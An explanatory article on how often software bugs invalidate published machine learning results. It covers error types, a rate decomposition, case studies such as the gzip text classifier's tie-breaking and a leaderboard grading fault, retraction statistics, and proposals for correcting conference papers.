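# How often software bugs invalidate published machine learning results

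## What it means for a bug to invalidate a result

Machine learning programs get better at a task by adjusting to examples instead of following rules written by a person. Most of the field's empirical findings are the output of code, and code has bugs, which are faults that make it do something other than what its authors intended or described. Many bugs crash the program, and someone fixes them quickly. A silent bug lets the program finish and give a plausible but wrong number, which can then go into a paper. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate how often published findings are wrong for this reason, and their figures differ widely, partly because they count different things.

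### The parts of an experiment, and where bugs get in

A typical experiment compares a new method with a baseline, usually an established or very simple method. Researchers divide a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, into training data and test data. They use the training data to produce a model, a program whose internal numbers are adjusted until its answers fit that data. They then run the model on the test data, which was not used in training, and score its answers with a metric such as the percentage correct. They do the same for the baseline. If the new method scores 84% and the baseline 81%, the researchers claim an improvement. That claim depends on the difference between the two scores, so a bug that affects either score can invalidate it.

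Bugs can enter at any of these steps. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited seven simulated benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring) for robot-control models. In one, the loading code took the robot's instruction from an outdated filename, so it told the robot to turn a stove on while the scoring code required the stove to be off. *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) found that, in widely used speech software, the filler that pads short audio clips to a common length can corrupt the calculation inside the model.

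A bug's effect on the baseline is easy to overlook. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that plan experiments they cannot undo, a prediction component received its input fields in the wrong order. After the fix, the language models' results barely changed, but the baseline's average rose from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre. All three differences in one set of tests then became statistically significant (too large to put down to chance), and some effects that had been significant disappeared.

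Scoring code can also have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined a benchmark in which AI agents carry out a simulated user's requests in a database. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution to find the correct final state, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. Chen's software read the database a second time after that step, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Fixing the bug lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. The benchmark's own software scores each run only once, so this case is not evidence against scores that other people obtained with it.

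### Bugs and their neighbours

Code can also do exactly what the researchers wanted and still produce a worthless number because the experiment was badly designed, which is a methodology error. One of the robot benchmarks counted a success whenever a bottle reached the bin's zone, even if the arm had knocked it off the table and it had rolled there. Chen and colleagues count such errors separately from bugs, reporting 22 bugs and 4 "design limitations". But *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for scanning scientific code, uses the term "methodology bugs" for problems such as data leakage, where information that should be unavailable at prediction time reaches the model and inflates its score.

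A paper-code mismatch is a difference between what a paper says was done and what its released code does. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) give the example of a model component that the paper describes as rescaling and shifting its input freely, while the code restricts both adjustments to the range from 0 to 1. The code may be wrong, or it may do what the authors intended and they simplified the text. Papi and colleagues call research code correct only when it performs exactly the operations in the paper, which makes every such mismatch a fault. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explicitly exclude bugs from their collection because, they say, a bug is independent of the paper's scientific description.

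Finally, a paper can contain a wrong number that no code produced, such as a copying or arithmetic mistake. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked whether the figures in 49 papers on predicting software defects were arithmetically and statistically possible, and found demonstrable errors in 22. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) reports an inconsistency ratio of 22.4% between text and code across 44 bioinformatics projects. Neither figure is a bug rate, because Shepperd's team checked reported results rather than code, and the bioinformatics researchers did not assess whether the software was correct.

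### Four levels of harm

The mildest bugs do not change the output, because the faulty line may never run or may run only on cases that do not occur in the data. Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam (2021), in *The Challenge of Reproducible ML*, looked at bugs in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and found no evidence that they affected the performance of trained models. Their dataset was small, so this is weak evidence that such bugs are harmless, but it shows why the number of bugs cannot be treated as the number of wrong results.

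At the next level, a reported number changes but the order of the methods stays the same. On one robot task, choosing a mahjong tile, fixes by Chen and colleagues raised the baseline's success rate from 18% to 35% and the success rates of the three other methods by 6 to 10 percentage points. The baseline had the highest success rate both before and after the fixes.

A bug is more serious when it changes how methods rank. On a task with QR codes, the same team's repairs moved the baseline from 3 points behind one rival to 6 points ahead. In their most striking case, on another task, the baseline went from last to first as its success rate rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. But all four methods had scored below 1% before the fix, and all four scored between 52% and 54% after it, so the original scores were badly wrong but the reversal in rank amounts to fractions of a point.

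The last level is a changed conclusion. A bug invalidates a result only at this level, where the published finding no longer holds once someone corrects the error. A reversed ranking often changes the conclusion, since "our method beats the baseline" is a claim about rank, but a paper may rest its case on something else. The size of the numerical change doesn't determine whether the conclusion changes. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a defect in its own code that had a modest numerical effect, but the corrected tables reversed the paper's central conclusion.

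### From bugs to invalidated results

These levels suggest a way to break the question up:

share of invalidated results = (share of papers with a bug) × (share of those in which a bug alters a reported number) × (share of those in which the alteration overturns the conclusion)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 50% (500) have a bug. A bug changes a reported number in 40% of those (200), and the conclusion no longer holds in 10% of those 200 (20 papers, or 2% of the total). The claims that 50% of papers are buggy and that 2% are invalid could therefore both describe the same 1,000 papers. Each step has to count papers rather than bugs, because otherwise a paper with five bugs would be counted five times. The calculation also excludes methodology errors, which invalidate results separately from bugs.

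Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, made a longer estimate of the same kind, starting from lines of code. Soergel assumed that a medium-sized biology analysis has 100,000 lines, of which 20% run, with 10 errors per 1,000 lines, a 10% chance that an error meaningfully changes the outcome, and a 10% chance that the wrong outcome looks plausible. Multiplying these gives two harmful errors per run, and Soergel put the probability of a wrong output at effectively 100%. If errors occur independently, however, an average of two still leaves about a 14% chance of none. For a careful 1,000-line program, using more optimistic guesses, Soergel estimated 5%. Soergel called the inputs "rank speculation", and the gap between 5% and 100% shows that such estimates are of little use until someone measures the inputs.

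The last factor is the hardest to measure. Psychology offers a rough comparison. Heyman and Maerten (2020), in *Correction notices in psychology*, read 214 correction notices from three journals. Some result changed in 65 of them (30%), and only 3 of those 65 notices stated that the main conclusion also changed. That would put the factor near 5%, but there are reasons to think this is too low. In 29 of the 65 notices the authors did not address the conclusion, the other authors were judging their own work, and the study excluded retractions, where the worst cases end up. Heyman and Maerten themselves judged that, of 476 corrected results that bore on a main finding, 151 weakened the original conclusion, 73 strengthened it, and the rest were unclear. The notices also cover all kinds of mistakes, not just faulty code.

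### Why the known rate is lower than the true rate

An error reaches the public record only if someone finds it and someone then admits it. Errors are hard to find because, as Soergel describes, researchers notice crashes and absurd outputs during development and fix the bugs behind them, so the bugs left in published code are mostly those whose output looks reasonable. Outsiders can inspect the code only if it is available. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the proportion of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they tracked.

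Researchers also don't always disclose the problems they find in their own work. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, surveyed 316 scientists, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. Only 17% of the cases they described were on the public record. The respondents were volunteers, many of them psychologists, and they blamed questionable practices such as selective reporting more often than anything else, so the survey is only weak evidence about bugs. One case in the same project did involve a bug. Julia Strand discovered that a timer in a listening experiment had an unintended delay in one condition, and that this delay had produced the published effect. Strand told the journal and published corrected results.

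People who find an error in a machine learning paper often have no journal to report it to, because the field publishes mainly through conferences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest conferences generally lack both a way to attach errata and an editorial board that could remove a flawed paper. They mention a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, which is a methodology error rather than a bug. The researcher thought the field would not value a publication about it, and the correction appeared only on Twitter.

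In the invented example, 20 of 1,000 papers had false conclusions. If people find the error in 30% of those 20 papers and make 17% of their discoveries public, about one of the errors will be publicly known.

### Reproducible and correct

Reproducing a result means obtaining it again with the original authors' code and data. This is a useful test, but the rerun includes any bug that was in the original code. *Learning from reproducing computational results*, which adopts a similar definition from the US National Academies, explicitly sets aside the scientific correctness of the results.

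A formula makes the point precisely. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, write a measured score as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the score that the experiment, as specified, would give on average if someone carried it out faithfully, D is the shift that comes from departing from that specification, and ε is the random variation between runs. Averaging over many runs shrinks ε and leaves D where it was. They use the formula for attempts to rerun an experiment, but it fits the original run equally well. If a bug adds four points to a method's score, everyone who runs the same code will get the same four points, and the close agreement will look like confirmation.

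Reimplementation, which means writing new code from the paper's description, has a better chance of exposing D, since a second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake. Soergel would trust a result only after seeing it several times with completely different software. But when two programs disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. *scicode-lint* describes experiments from the 1990s by Les Hatton in which independent implementations of the same algorithms should have matched to six significant figures but matched to only one.

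### Measuring a checker

A checker is a person, program or AI model that examines finished work for errors. Suppose one goes through the same 1,000 invented papers, looking for the 20 whose conclusions fail:

| | Conclusion fails | Conclusion holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Checker passes it | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of papers that are faulty, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of faulty papers that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound papers that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are faulty, here 16 of 114, or 14%, so about six in seven flags are wrong. Precision is this low because the base rate is low. If 200 of the 1,000 papers were faulty, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 160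 correct flags and 80 false ones, and precision would rise to 67%.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can check the flags one by one. Measuring recall requires a complete list of errors, which nobody has for published papers. Researchers instead use errors that someone has already reported, or plant new ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych report that the best AI models in their test found 46.7% of real paper-code mismatches, counting only the 92 mismatches that earlier readers had noticed and written down. Mismatches that every reader missed are excluded, and they may well be harder to find.

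## Cases in which a code error overturned a finding

In *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed sorting texts by topic with gzip, a common file-compression program. They reported that it beat BERT, a widely used language model with about 109 million parameters, on all five datasets whose text was unlike anything in BERT's original training data. The paper appeared at a major language-processing conference that July and attracted a lot of attention. Much of gzip's advantage came from how the code scored its answers.

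### Classifying text with a file compressor

gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. If two texts share many words and phrases, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. Jiang and colleagues used an existing formula that turns this into a distance. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

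distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they compress to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If they have little in common and need 210 bytes together, the distance is (210 − 100)/120, or 0.92.

The program classifies a new text with the k-nearest-neighbours method, which needs no training. It measures the text's distance to every labelled text in the training data, finds the k nearest and takes the most common label among them.

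Jiang and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours, to 2. This is an odd choice, because two neighbours with the same label give the same answer as the nearest one alone, and two with different labels leave a tie that has to be broken some other way. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), credits the programmer Ken Schutte with noticing that the code counted a tied prediction as correct if either label was right, whereas BERT had to give one answer per text. A classifier in real use can't break ties this way, because nobody knows the right label yet.

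### What a fair tie-break gives

The size of the advantage follows from a short calculation. In a test set of n texts, let U be the number for which both neighbours have the right label, and S the number for which exactly one does. If neither neighbour is right, the answer is wrong under any rule. The code's optimistic rule counts every split as a success, while a pessimistic rule would count every split as a failure:

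optimistic accuracy O = (U + S) / n

pessimistic accuracy P = U / n

A program that picks one of the two labels at random will be right in half of the splits on average, so its expected accuracy is

E = (U + S/2) / n = (O + P) / 2

The fair score is the mean of the optimistic and pessimistic scores. The published score is too high by S/2n, half the share of texts with one right and one wrong neighbour.

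Opitz (2023) used this formula to recalculate the results in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*. On the Kirundi news dataset, gzip's accuracy was 0.905 under the optimistic rule and 0.807 with random tie-breaking. The gap implies that about 20% of the texts had one right and one wrong neighbour. Of the 923 test articles, roughly 654 had two right neighbours and 181 had one of each. The code counted all 181 as correct, though random tie-breaking would get only about half of them right.

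Opitz also tried k = 1, which uses the label of the nearer neighbour. This tests the method more fairly than a coin toss, since the nearer neighbour's label is correct more often than the other one's. The table shows the results of both corrections for four of the five datasets on which Jiang and colleagues had reported beating BERT.

| Dataset | gzip, optimistic | gzip, random tie-break | gzip, nearest label | BERT |
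|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| Kirundi news | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.858 | 0.879 |
| Swahili news | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.897 |
| Filipino dengue | 0.998 | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

Gzip's wins on the three African-language datasets disappear under either correction. The Kinyarwanda result is nearly even if the nearest label decides, since the 0.3-percentage-point gap is about 13 articles out of 4,300. Across these three datasets and four English ones, random tie-breaking lowers gzip's mean accuracy from 0.820 to 0.730, compared with 0.881 for BERT.

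The paper also claimed that gzip was competitive with neural networks that had no earlier training on other text. Jiang and colleagues supported this partly by comparing gzip with the average of their other methods, which gzip beat on all four English datasets that Opitz rechecked. With random tie-breaking, gzip is below the average on all four, though only barely on two. If the nearest label breaks ties, gzip matches the average on one dataset and is slightly above it on another. The average is a little too high, because two of the methods in it also used nearest neighbours and had the same generous scoring.

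### A second fault in the same paper

Opitz reports that the training and test sets for the Filipino dataset appeared to be identical, presumably because of a data-loading fault. Jiang and colleagues list 4,000 training texts and 500 test texts, so they evidently did not intend the sets to match.

The corrected scores fit that explanation. If every test text is also in the training data, its nearest neighbour is an exact copy with the right label, so accuracy with one neighbour should be almost perfect, and it is 0.999. The second neighbour is a different text that may well have a different label, so choosing randomly between the two lowers accuracy to 0.851. This overlap is an extreme form of data leakage, and it would help any method that can memorise its training data, including BERT. The dataset therefore can't show which method is better, and Opitz left it out of the averages.

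Of the five reported wins over BERT, three were therefore reversed and one was meaningless. Opitz did not recalculate the fifth, which was on a large collection of Chinese news written in the Latin alphabet. Jiang and colleagues had reported 0.975 for gzip and 0.952 for BERT on that dataset, and computing its distances had taken them two days.

### What survived, and whether it was a bug

Jiang and colleagues also reported that gzip did especially well with only five labelled examples per topic, which gives large models little to learn from. The corrected results support only part of this finding. On Kinyarwanda news, they reported 0.458 for gzip and 0.240 for BERT. Opitz's corrected figure for gzip is 0.266 if ties are broken at random and 0.340 if the nearest label decides, so gzip is still ahead. On Swahili news, gzip's lead shrinks from 23 points to 2 or 3, which is within the margin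 of error that Jiang and colleagues gave for BERT. On Kirundi news, BERT is now ahead.

But Opitz found that a much older method, a simple classifier that counts the words in each text, did better than either. With five examples per topic, it scored 0.461, 0.596 and 0.639 on the Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili datasets. With the full training data, it almost matched BERT, with a mean accuracy of 0.878. The practical case for gzip was that it needed less computation than large neural networks, but the word-counting classifier needed even less and was more accurate than gzip.

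In an appendix to the paper, the authors wrote that they used k = 2 for all the methods that involve no training and reported the "maximum possible accuracy" for each. This disclosed the scoring rule, but the results tables label the figures only as test accuracy, and the 14-line program printed in the paper returns only one label per text.

The case is hard to classify because the paper's appendix and its printed program describe different scoring methods. If the appendix describes the intended method, the code worked as intended and the fault is a methodology error. If the printed program does, the scoring code did something else, which is a paper-code mismatch. The claim of beating BERT on all five datasets fails either way, but reviewers could disagree about whether to count the case as a bug. The data-loading fault is much more clearly a bug.

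The blog post describing Schutte's analysis of the scoring problem is dated 26 July 2023, twelve days after the conference ended.

### A model-size estimate that fell by a factor of six

In April 2026 another surprising result spread on social media, and readers again checked the code. AI companies rarely reveal how many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) their models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposed estimating the number from how many obscure facts a model knows, since storing more facts takes more parameters. Li asked models of known size 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, fitted a line relating score to size, and used the line to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts were secret. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters.

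Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran Li's code and found that it did not match Li's paper. The code gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, then averaged these scores within each tier. The paper stated that a tier's average could be negative, but the code raised every negative average to zero.

The floor mostly affected small models, which tend to guess on questions they can't answer correctly. It raised the smallest models' scores from about −0.39 to about 0.05, and the largest models' scores from 0.51 to 0.57. This narrowed the gap between small and large models and flattened the line relating score to size, so a given difference in score corresponded to a larger difference in size. From the slopes that Benjamin and Lawrence report, a model that scored 0.1 higher than another would be estimated to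 be 4.8 times as large with the floor, but only 2.3 times as large without it.

Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, such as questions about a researcher who shares a name with other well-cited researchers. With both changes, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They attribute the large original estimates mainly to the floor, but that figure reflects both corrections, so it does not isolate the effect of the code. They also warn against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size, because a method whose estimate changes this much with a scoring choice can't support a precise answer.

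The error invalidated the estimates that had made the paper famous, but much of the research behind them held up. Knowledge of obscure facts still rose steadily with model size, and models of the same size had not become better at recalling such facts over time.

In a revised version, Li gives wrong answers zero points instead of −1, so no tier can have a negative average and the question of a floor no longer arises. Li also filters out ambiguous questions and gives ranges instead of single estimates for the secret models. Li writes in the abstract that the overall relationship is robust to scoring choices "while individual estimates are not". The correction is unusually complete, and the preprint format made it easy because an author can replace a preprint at any time.

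### A leaderboard that did not grade half the work

Some influential results appear on public leaderboards instead of in papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ranks AI agents on standard tests, including one in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated airline customer. HAL ran nine language models on this test in two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. One scaffold was written for the test, and the other, called the Generalist, was meant for any task. The Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower on the 41 tasks that involved the booking database, which suggested that general-purpose agents are much less accurate than specialized ones.

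*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the rule for when grading happens. The test's software grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends, either because the agent takes a closing action, such as transferring the customer to a human, or because the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a last message and quit, and the simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal. In those cases, the software recorded a failure without comparing the database with the correct result. It graded 98% of attempts with the specialised scaffold but only 51% with the Generalist.

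Liu graded the missing attempts from the saved records, using the test's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the overall result became a tie.

Part of this gain is weak evidence of skill, because some tasks only require the agent to look something up. The correct final database for these tasks is the one the agent started with, so an agent that does nothing will pass. The comparison is still fair, because the same rule had always applied to the specialised scaffold. On tasks that required a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. In the 23 newly graded successes on those tasks, though, the agent had made the required change itself, so the leaderboard had wrongly recorded them as failures.

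The correction also changed the average more than the individual comparisons. The Generalist trailed with eight of the nine models before the correction and with seven afterward, often by margins too small to be conclusive. The corrected results no longer support the conclusion that the general-purpose scaffold has a large disadvantage on this test.

Liu found two more faults in HAL's records. The cost figures included some model calls twice in 70 of the 134 runs Liu examined, so one run listed at $149.98 had actually cost $74.99. The double counting affected only some entries, so it changed which agents looked like good value. The saved transcripts also mixed the grading software's actions with the agent's own.

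Liu reported all three problems on 3 September 2026. A HAL maintainer confirmed them on 7 October, and the team added warnings to the leaderboard. The archived numbers had not changed by 3 November, so anyone who downloads them without reading the notes will still get the wrong result.

Replacing old scores can also introduce errors. Liu examined a related test, τ²-bench, which lets users regrade saved attempts with newer grading code. Part of that code identified a special type of run by one exact agent name. Four files had a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the test without some of the tools the agent had used, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program issued warnings but still printed a score.

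### An error caught from inside

*Sample More, Reflect Less*, a comparison of ways to get better answers from a language model by using more computation, describes an error that outsiders might never have found. The methods included majority voting among several answers and Best-of-N, in which a model writes several answers and then selects one. The analysis code took a majority vote whenever a record contained a list of answers. Best-of-N records also contained such a list, so the code ignored the model's selection and scored the method as if it were majority voting.

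In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a code error made Best-of-N appear to score 0.3 to 3.2 points above the baseline. That was a believable result for a method that doesn't help much, and "nothing in the results looked anomalous," according to the paper. The researchers noticed the problem only because they calculated the accuracy of the model's selections separately for another part of the paper. The selections were 8 to 17 points less accurate than the main table's figures for Best-of-N, which matched the majority vote to the decimal place in all four settings. Best-of-N was therefore at least about 5 points below the baseline, which means it was making the answers worse.

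The researchers disclosed the bug in an appendix. If they had not needed the second calculation, the wrong figure would probably have stayed in the main table, and a reader would have had little reason to question it.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

These cases show that faults in scoring code and data handling can change a conclusion, and that the wrong numbers can look ordinary. The effects can be large and can go in either direction. The scoring rule made gzip look better than it was, and the HAL grader made the Generalist look worse.

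These cases do not show how common such errors are, because they are not a random sample. The gzip paper drew scrutiny because its claim was surprising and many people saw it. Opitz notes that its code repository gained more than 1,500 stars, a kind of public bookmark, in a few days. A paper with an equally serious error but a modest, expected result would attract fewer readers and give them less reason to check it. The known cases probably also have larger effects than average, since few people would write about a correction that moves a score by half a point.

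The checks also required unusually few resources. Schutte could read the gzip code, Benjamin and Lawrence could rerun Li's code, and Liu worked from saved records without running any agents. Few outsiders could afford to repeat an experiment that took months of training on expensive hardware.

A rise in the number of cases would be hard to interpret. Benjamin and Lawrence each spent 8 to 10 hours on their check, with AI tools writing much of the code, and they estimate that it would have taken 15 to 20 hours each with the previous generation of coding assistants. As checking gets easier, people will find more errors even if researchers make no more than before. The same tools also make it easier to produce papers that nobody has checked carefully, so the number of errors made and the number found could both be rising.

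Liu's audit comes closest to having a denominator. In a few days, Liu found four kinds of error across two leaderboards. But two leaderboards are a tiny sample, and Liu did not pick them at random. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because other leaderboards are built in similar ways, which is reasonable, but the audit did not measure how common they are. Measuring a rate would require defining a set of results in advance, without regard to which ones look suspicious, and checking them all.

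## What retraction records count and miss

A retraction is a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Retraction records cover millions of papers that nobody selected for having surprising results, but most retractions have little to do with code, which limits their use for estimating how often bugs invalidate results. Most studies of retractions use the database of Retraction Watch, a non-profit organisation that collects the notices and categorises the reasons for each one.

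### Retractions in computer science

Shepperd and Yousefi (2023), in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, found 2,816 computer science papers among the 33,955 retractions in the database in May 2022. They put the rate at about 0.08% of papers in the field. The recorded reasons differ sharply from those in other disciplines:

| Recorded reason | Computer science | Other disciplines |
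|---|---|---|
| Fake peer review | 20.3% | 5.4% |
| Randomly generated paper | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| Inappropriate citations | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Problem with results | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| Problem with data | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Problem with analysis | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Little or no information | 55.9% | 26.0% |

Retraction Watch can list more than one reason for retracting a paper. It would probably record a bug as a problem with the analysis or the results, and both reasons are rare in computer science retractions. More than half of the retractions came with little or no explanation, so the low counts don't mean that computer scientists make fewer mistakes.

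Publishers often retract computer science papers in bulk. About 69% of the 2,816 retracted papers were conference papers, and the numbers rose steeply between 2009 and 2011 because IEEE, a large engineering society, retracted papers from several whole conferences. One 2011 conference on electronic business accounted for more than 1,200 retractions, though not all were in computer science. Half of the computer science retractions came within 68 days of publication. Few people could find a silent bug, prove that it mattered and persuade a publisher to retract the paper in that time, but a publisher can act that quickly if it learns that a conference's peer review was a sham.

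Retraction rates also depend on how hard a publisher looks for problems. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. Shepperd and Yousefi had counted 32 computer science retractions at Hindawi by May 2022. Hindawi then investigated its special issues, which are collections of articles that often have guest editors, and by February 2026 the database held 11,486 Hindawi retractions across all fields.

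Menghui Li (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, attributes the recent surge in retractions largely to low-quality and fraudulent papers. Some come from paper mills, which write fake manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. A paper-mill article may contain faulty code or no real experiment, but either way its retraction doesn't help measure how often honest researchers make programming mistakes.

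### Retractions in artificial intelligence

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) examined 335 retracted journal articles about AI. The most common reason was compromised peer review, and 82% of the articles had appeared in special issues. The notices for 127 articles gave only a generic list of possible concerns. One notice cited statistical errors, and none named a fault in code.

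Editors or outside investigators started nearly all of these retractions. The authors alone requested only five, including the one for statistical errors. That is only one case, but it is what one would expect, since authors are often in the best position to find their own honest errors.

The study excluded conference papers, and its search required the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in an article's title, abstract or keywords. Retractbase's *2025 Annual report* uses a broader definition of AI and gives a much larger total of 8,827 items, or 7.8% of the retracted articles and retraction notices in its database. That percentage is a share of retractions, so it does not show what proportion of AI papers publishers retract.

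Hicsonmez and colleagues quote a retraction rate of 0.05% for AI and machine learning from Nag, Roy and Sudhier (2025), *Global perspectives on retracted papers in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, but do not describe that study's sample. This matters because conferences publish many papers and rarely retract them individually, so including conference papers could lower the rate without any difference in quality. The same caution applies to Shepperd and Yousefi's similar figure of 0.08% for computer science as a whole, and neither percentage is a rate of code errors.

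### Honest errors in medical research

Medical journals have been retracting papers for longer, and their notices tend to be more informative. In *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from misconduct. They took papers in clinical and translational research (work that connects laboratory science with medicine) whose recorded reasons for retraction involved data or analysis, and excluded any coded as gross misconduct, which left 884 notices.

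Of these, 248 (28%) described problems with preparing or analysing data. This category includes faults that a program can easily contain, such as a wrong unit conversion, a bad merge of two files or a miscoded variable. In some of the retracted studies, the researchers had swapped the treatment and control labels, which can reverse a finding without producing any odd-looking numbers. But the category also includes poor choices of statistical method, which are methodology errors. Another 367 notices (42%) described problems with obtaining the data, such as contaminated samples or misidentified cell lines.

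The 28% is therefore an upper limit on the share of code errors among retractions that the researchers had selected for data problems. It can't be applied to all retractions, and it doesn't measure the share of published papers that contain such errors. It is also hard to separate errors from misconduct. Baldridge and colleagues suspected that some authors who reported "lost" data or "serious statistical errors" were covering up fabrication. In earlier studies that they cite, estimates of the share of retractions caused by unintentional errors range from 21% to 62%, partly because it is hard to infer intent from a notice.

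Schindler, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Retracted articles use less free and open-source software and cite it worse*, looked for mentions of software in 1,924 retraction notices and 3,271 retracted articles. They found that software errors or misuse had caused some of the retractions. The retracted articles also used less free and open-source software than other articles from the same years, fields and ranks of journal. This could be because open code helps people catch errors, or because careful researchers prefer open tools. The finding is of limited use for machine learning, where nearly everyone builds on open-source libraries.

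### How conferences correct papers

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the leading machine learning conferences, do not publish their proceedings through any of the ten publishers in Oppenlaender's study. Unlike journals, they have no permanent editors. Their organisers change each year and have usually moved on by the time someone finds an error. Schaeffer and colleagues report that nothing can force authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and that few do so voluntarily even after admitting a mistake.

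A retraction rate can reveal little about error correction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes journals and conference proceedings, has 354 retractions, or 5.65 per 10,000 papers, which is unremarkable beside other publishers' rates. But 98.3% of those retractions relate to one incident. The remainder is about six retractions in a catalogue that goes back to 1997, or roughly 1 in 100,000 papers. ACM's record includes no retractions for misconduct, plagiarism or concerns about data, which are among the most common reasons elsewhere.

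ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". It also keeps a private archive of works removed from its website, so outsiders can't check what it removed or why. Oppenlaender contrasts this with the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which most large publishers follow. ACM has adopted those guidelines for 48 of its journals, but not for everything it publishes.

People who find errors in conference papers use other channels. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see them and that they carry little weight. Schaeffer used a comment to accuse the researchers behind one submission of deliberately suppressing contrary evidence. According to the group, the official overseeing the reviews rejected the paper, but others overruled that decision and the conference selected it for special recognition. The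 group acknowledges that anecdotes like this probably have another side.

Critics can also publish elsewhere, though usually for a much smaller audience. One critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it disputes. Sometimes the criticism isn't collected in a single document that others can cite. Doc2Vec, a method for representing texts as lists of numbers, comes from a 2014 paper with nearly 14,000 citations. One of the paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

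A formal retraction doesn't always reach readers. Shepperd and Yousefi sampled 120 retracted computer science papers and, for 18% of them, found no publicly available copy clearly labeled as retracted. Other researchers had cited 76 of the 120 at least a year after retraction.

### The proposed refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could submit papers that challenge earlier work, including their own. Independent reviewers would assess each submission, and the criticised paper's authors could take part in the review. An accepted critique would count as a publication at a major conference, which would give researchers a career reason to write up the errors they find. The organisers would probably begin with a pilot.

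The track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose would cover much more than bugs. They rejected the name "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while the paper's account of it is misleading. They describe five disputes at some length, and none is about faulty code. The disputes concern weak baselines, a wrong formula, a lack of novelty, unrealistic assumptions, and features that researchers had built into a model and then reported as emerging naturally.

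One objection is that conferences should improve reviewing before publication instead. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is impractical because reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks and are in short supply, with NeurIPS receiving more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. But their proposal would draw on the same reviewers, and judging whether a reported bug overturns a result may take more work than an ordinary review. A critique can also be wrong, and a false accusation would do more damage if a prestigious conference published it.

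The track is meant for claims in influential papers, so an error in an obscure one would probably still go unreported. Publishing a critique also does not by itself add a warning to the original paper, which readers may still find first.

Hicsonmez and colleagues are more hopeful about small checks before publication. They propose that authors submit their model's raw outputs and scoring code, so that a reviewer can read the code and recalculate the reported numbers. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one. A careful reviewer could have found the tie-breaking rule in the gzip paper this way. The check would miss most bugs in data preparation or training, because those have already affected the outputs the reviewer receives.

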